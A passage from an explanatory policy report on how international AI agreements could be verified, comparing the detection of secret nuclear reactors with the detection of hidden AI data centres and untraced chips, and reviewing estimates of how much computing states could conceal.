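|---|---|---|
| Power or heat | Under 0.5 MW for the Yongbyon hall, 20 to 25 MW of heat for al-Kibar | From about 10 MW to over 1,000 MW |
| Distinctive contents | Uranium, plutonium, reactor graphite | Chips that companies sell for many purposes |
| Traces for sampling | Uranium particles, detectable years later | None |
| Duty to declare | Agreement with the IAEA | Usually none |
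| Who may enter | Inspectors, if the state cooperates | The owner, its staff and contractors, sometimes local officials |
| Paper trail | Mostly secret purchases | Sales figures, permits, tenders, job advertisements |

Large AI sites are easier to detect than a small reactor. Syria could hide al-Kibar's cooling in a pipe to the river because the reactor produced only a modest amount of heat. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 42 megajoules as it warms by 10°C, so a 25 MW reactor needs about 0.6 cubic metres a second. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 24, or 40 times as much, as well as buried cables to carry its power. A data centre beside a big river could still be cooled this way, and an analyst who estimates a site's size by counting cooling units would have none to count. But the pumping station would be far larger than the one that helped reveal al-Kibar, and the warm water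 might show up in a thermal image.

Large AI sites are also more numerous and ordinary than reactors. Once analysts had recognised al-Kibar as a reactor, hardly anyone could offer an innocent reason for hiding it, whereas a hall full of AI chips might serve a bank, a film studio or a frontier developer. Inspectors in Syria could tell whether uranium in the soil was natural or enriched and see that it was in the form of reactor fuel. Computing leaves no such material to sample. The closest equivalent is a published model's weights, which in Moonshot's case matched a generation of chips but did not show where the model was trained.

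No inspectorate exists to settle disputes about AI sites, and the IAEA's experience shows that having one would not be enough. Syria kept the agency's inspectors away from important sites for more than a decade. Inspectors have not returned to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and Murphy reports that the agency no longer knows what has become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Iran and Syria had signed agreements to account for their nuclear material, so their refusal was itself a breach that others could cite, whereas the owner of an unannounced data centre who turns an analyst away has usually broken no rule.

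Kristensen's method works well for AI too. A claim about secret computing has to fit the supply of chips, just as Karber's warhead estimate had to fit the supply of plutonium, and analysts can refute a claim that doesn't fit without satellite images. But chip supply constrains claims less tightly than plutonium supply does. Leaked American estimates of China's plutonium ranged from 1.7 to 2.8 tons, while the top of Epoch AI's interval for chips smuggled into China is more than five times the bottom. Chips also change hands, whereas plutonium stays with the government that made it.

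Tracing numbers to their sources is just as useful. The claim that China has 6,000 times more computing power than appears on public lists and the headline that it had "secured" 115,000 Nvidia chips were both repeated more widely than their sources justified.

Analysts of AI sites can also learn from Acton's mistake, because the cooling method relies on equipment that an owner might leave out or conceal. Amazon's halls lack visible fans for ordinary engineering reasons, but an owner who wanted to hide a site could leave them out on purpose, perhaps in an old building, as at Yongbyon. This works best at a small scale, since a converted factory that needs 100 MW must get new power lines or turbines, as Colossus did. Analysts who watch only new construction would still miss a converted building, so changes to existing roofs and substations deserve as much attention as cleared land.

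AI's commercial nature is probably the greatest advantage AI analysts have over nuclear analysts. North Korea's nuclear program did not have to raise money from investors, recruit engineers on a public website or apply to a county for a generator permit. Most AI companies do at least one of these things, and their rivals and former employees talk to reporters. A government that built a cluster for its own use could withhold nearly all of those records, leaving analysts to rely mainly on tip-offs and the site's power and heat.

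## Estimates of how much computing could stay hidden

No publicly known case shows how well analysts could detect a large AI cluster that a government was trying to hide, so estimates of how much computing could stay hidden are theoretical. The two most detailed, both from July 2026, measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a single site must be for outsiders not to recognise it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy plan in the form of a scenario, comes with an estimate of how many chips a whole country could hide from a rival trying to count them.

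### Why small sites are hard to recognise

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each H100-equivalent draws about 1 kilowatt, and they compare four sizes of site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | If the owner hides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Detectable |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable |
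| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive outside |

A site's appearance changes most between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a small building, make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on supermarkets and mid-size offices. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container, and its cooling would resemble the packaged units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

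A smaller site also generates fewer documents and tip-offs, because it employs fewer people and attracts less attention. Analysts therefore lose these sources at about the same site size at which images stop helping.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners did not try to hide them. If the owners did try, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site near 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss concealment only briefly and treat their conclusions about it as very uncertain. The study of underwater data centres examined one hiding place, the sea bed, in more detail and judged it a comparatively unlikely choice.

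"Detectable" here means only that a site looks different from ordinary buildings, not that anyone has found one by searching a country. The limit of 10,000 rests on one test of Clymer's image classifier and on engineering arguments about cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and say that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. The limit may also be too low, because a large site can lack visible cooling, as Amazon's data halls do.

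Satellites detect heat, so the amount of computing that could stay hidden depends on how efficient the chips are. The figures for Colossus 2 imply about 0.86 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, and those for Huawei's Horinger campus imply about 2.1. A 10 MW site could therefore hold about 11,600 H100-equivalents with Nvidia's recent chips but only about 4,800 with Huawei's. A Chinese project that relied on domestic chips would give off more than twice as much heat for the same computing, making it easier to detect. Each new generation of chips lets an owner fit more computing into a site that satellites can barely distinguish.

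### A ceiling of about a million chips

The analysis also makes an estimate from chip supply. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to named owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the other 4.5 million, which would leave "on the order of a million" untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

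The figure of one million is a judgement, because it does not rest on a calculation of how many of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents analysts could trace. It is also a limit on supply and is little help in estimating how much computing anyone could hide in one place. A single cluster of a million H100-equivalents would be nearly as large as Colossus 2.

A more serious problem is that analysts may know who owns a chip but not which building it is in, and a government could order a company to hand over chips that analysts had already counted as traced. The ceiling therefore applies better to a private group with no ties to a known owner than to a state. It also needs regular updating because the world's stock of chips is growing. If the untraced share has stayed the same, the ceiling has already risen to about two million.

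### The AI Futures Project's estimate

*AI 2040* recommends an agreement, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the project expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, put the share of AI computing in large sites that states could declare at about 99%.

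The project estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million, or 0.75%. The 1.5% of chips that Alexander describes as unlocated is closer to the top of the project's range than to its median.

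The median leaves out the chance that someone discovers the secret project after it begins. The researchers think discovery is very likely for a large project, though they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions. The main scenario uses a smaller secret project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

These numbers depend heavily on judgement. In *Plan A*, a post listing further work for the project, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain. The estimates also depend on the standard of "unambiguous evidence", since a government might strongly suspect a diversion that the estimate counts as undetected, and might act on that suspicion.

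Past smuggling provides a rough check on Plan A's estimate. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was 3.3% of the world's stock at the time, more than twice the share that Plan A would leave unlocated. Sellers' records would not have led to those chips, because the smugglers lied about the chips' destinations. The two estimates are still compatible if production grows faster than smuggling, since 660,000 would be only 0.3% of the stock in 2029. But if smugglers kept taking 3.3%, there would be 6.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents by then, over four times the project's median. Most of them would presumably belong to ordinary companies, which the Chinese government could order to declare them if it kept its word. If it intended to cheat, it would have a supply of chips that American records could not account for.

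### Why the two estimates differ

The ceiling of one million and the median of 1.5 million are close only by coincidence. The first is about 5% of the chips that existed at the end of 2025, and the second is 0.75% of a much larger stock three years later. Applying the AI Futures Project's percentages to today's stock of roughly 40 million would give a range of 40,000 to 560,000, with a median of about 300,000.

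The estimates differ mostly because the studies assume different levels of access. Koopmanschap and Barten start from chips that public estimates cannot trace. Plan A assumes that two governments can read sellers' records, put inspectors in chip factories and send auditors to data centres, which are powers that independent analysts don't have.

The studies also measure different quantities, since a country's total could be spread over many sites. A secret stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would fill 150 sites of 10,000 each, all near the limit of what satellites might distinguish. Splitting the chips makes each site harder to recognise but gives observers more chances to find one. If every site had an independent 2% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that all 150 stayed hidden that year would be about 5%. The 2% is invented, and the chances would not be independent, but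 the example shows why a large hidden total is harder to keep secret than the size of any one building suggests.

Critics of Plan A mostly accept that a secret project would be small compared with the open ones, but question whether that makes it safe. Alexander reports the project's calculation that a state with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan lets countries accumulate a great deal of computing that they could suddenly switch to AI research. Forethought thinks a single project that did this in secret could have superintelligence within a week. Finding every hidden building would not remove this danger, because it comes from undeclared use of known chips.

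Readers who discussed the AI Futures Project's plan online disagreed about how well limits on computing would work. One expected researchers to discover and publish a training method efficient enough for modest hardware, which would make limits on giant sites much less useful. Another replied that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing. A third thought that most AI chips fail after about five years, so a secret project with no new supply would gradually lose its computing power. None offered detailed evidence, but the claim about chip lifespan can be tested, and it would matter a great deal to an agreement meant to last until 2040.

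### How efficient training shrinks the target

A rule on AI training usually sets a limit on the number of operations in a training run. Converting that limit into chips shows how large a hidden site would have to be to break the rule. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days. That is about 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> for each one, so:

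H100-equivalents needed = operations in the run ÷ (1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup>)

A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about 90,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above that size.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, imagined a secret project with 100,000 chips working through the 2030s. He assumed that researchers would improve training efficiency by "an OOM or two" (one or two powers of ten), so that training an equally capable model would take a tenth or a hundredth of the operations.

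| Gain in training efficiency | Operations needed | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Detectable if not concealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>27</sup> | 90,000 | Yes |
| 10 times | 10<sup>26</sup> | 9,000 | Borderline |
| 100 times | 10<sup>25</sup> | 900 | Probably not |

The same model would at first need a site about as large as Horinger, and later one with the cooling equipment of a hotel. In Kokotajlo's example the change takes about ten years, so efficiency improves by 26 to 58% a year. If efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold gain would take about two years.

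Epoch AI's figure implies that chips run at about 65% of their peak speed, but AI companies were getting at most about 35% in very large runs in 2024. At 35%, every chip count in the table would be almost twice as high. Taking a year instead of 100 days would more than make up for this, because it would cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 3.7.

A fixed limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would also stop covering more efficient runs that produced equally capable models. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make the smallest illegal site harder to find. One proposal in the comparison would already ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a size that about 90 H100-equivalents could reach in 100 days. It would also require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or two servers, and analysts could not find two servers from outside by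 any method in this field.

Training on scattered computers is a more distant concern. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful training run on widely dispersed chips at about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that a frontier run on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is more than any country could assemble in secret.

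### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

If small sites are nearly invisible, a treaty has to track chips before they reach a site. Scher and Thiergart recommend this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partly because few companies make the chips, so governments can watch the supply. They add that secret data centres may be hard to detect, and that better methods for training across several sites make the size of any one building less informative. Chips are also more closely tied to the activity that the agreement would regulate. They would monitor data centres too, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

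There are two proposed ways to check where AI chips are. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they had permission to enter. The second way is to estimate each chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This would not require anyone to enter the building, but it would probably require chips with better protection against tampering than existing ones have.

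Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to take place at a few big sites as long as they are legal. If a treaty banned them, violators would probably split a run among groups of perhaps 5,000 chips. Inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small sites, so today's catalogues of giant campuses are a poor guide to what cheating would look like.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip were tracked, governments would need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new ones could reach a secret site. Chips that went missing before then would still be a problem, and the estimates of hidden computing all concern those chips.

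### What states could add

Most of the methods in these proposals are available only to governments or to inspectors whom governments have let in.

| Method | What it requires | Can independent analysts use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Money and skilled analysts | Yes |
| Permits, tenders, company filings | A government or company that publishes them | Yes, in some countries |
| Aerial photographs | Access to the airspace | Only where the state allows it |
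| Records of one customer's electricity use | The utility's cooperation | Rarely |
| Vibration and sound sensors | A position close to a suspected site | Rarely |
| Chip makers' customer lists | Legal powers or the company's consent | No, apart from leaks |
| Inspections and devices attached to chips | An agreement with the owner or state | No |
| Intercepted communications | An intelligence agency | No |

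The table explains much of the gap between the 98.5% that Plan A expects governments to locate and the 46% that Epoch AI's catalogue now covers. It also shows why better satellite images alone would not close that gap. Vibration and sound sensors, for instance, can help confirm a suspected site but cannot be used to search a whole country.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which should eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider the personnel methods the closest to ready, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people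 are. The technical layers still need considerable research. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and public documents among the "less robust" methods that could supplement the six layers.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is also optimistic that states could verify some agreements, and recommends research now to reduce the cost and security risks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Harack's methods for finding hidden sites include satellite and aerial images, power monitoring, whistleblowers and interviews. The other methods are inspections of chip factories and a register of chip locations. In both schemes, images help to find undeclared sites, but neither scheme relies on images alone to verify compliance.

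Six of the eight proposals in the comparison include satellite surveillance. The other two list no method for finding hidden computing, so an agreement based on either would monitor only the chips that states chose to declare.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation, and that officials track where American chips are sold. By combining satellite images with intercepted messages and reports from informants, these agencies could probably find sites that no public source would reveal.

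However, Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty checking what intelligence agencies find. This makes public evidence valuable, which is easy to miss because it falls outside the six layers. The American official who said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia would not explain how the government knew, but anyone could read the company's job advertisement.
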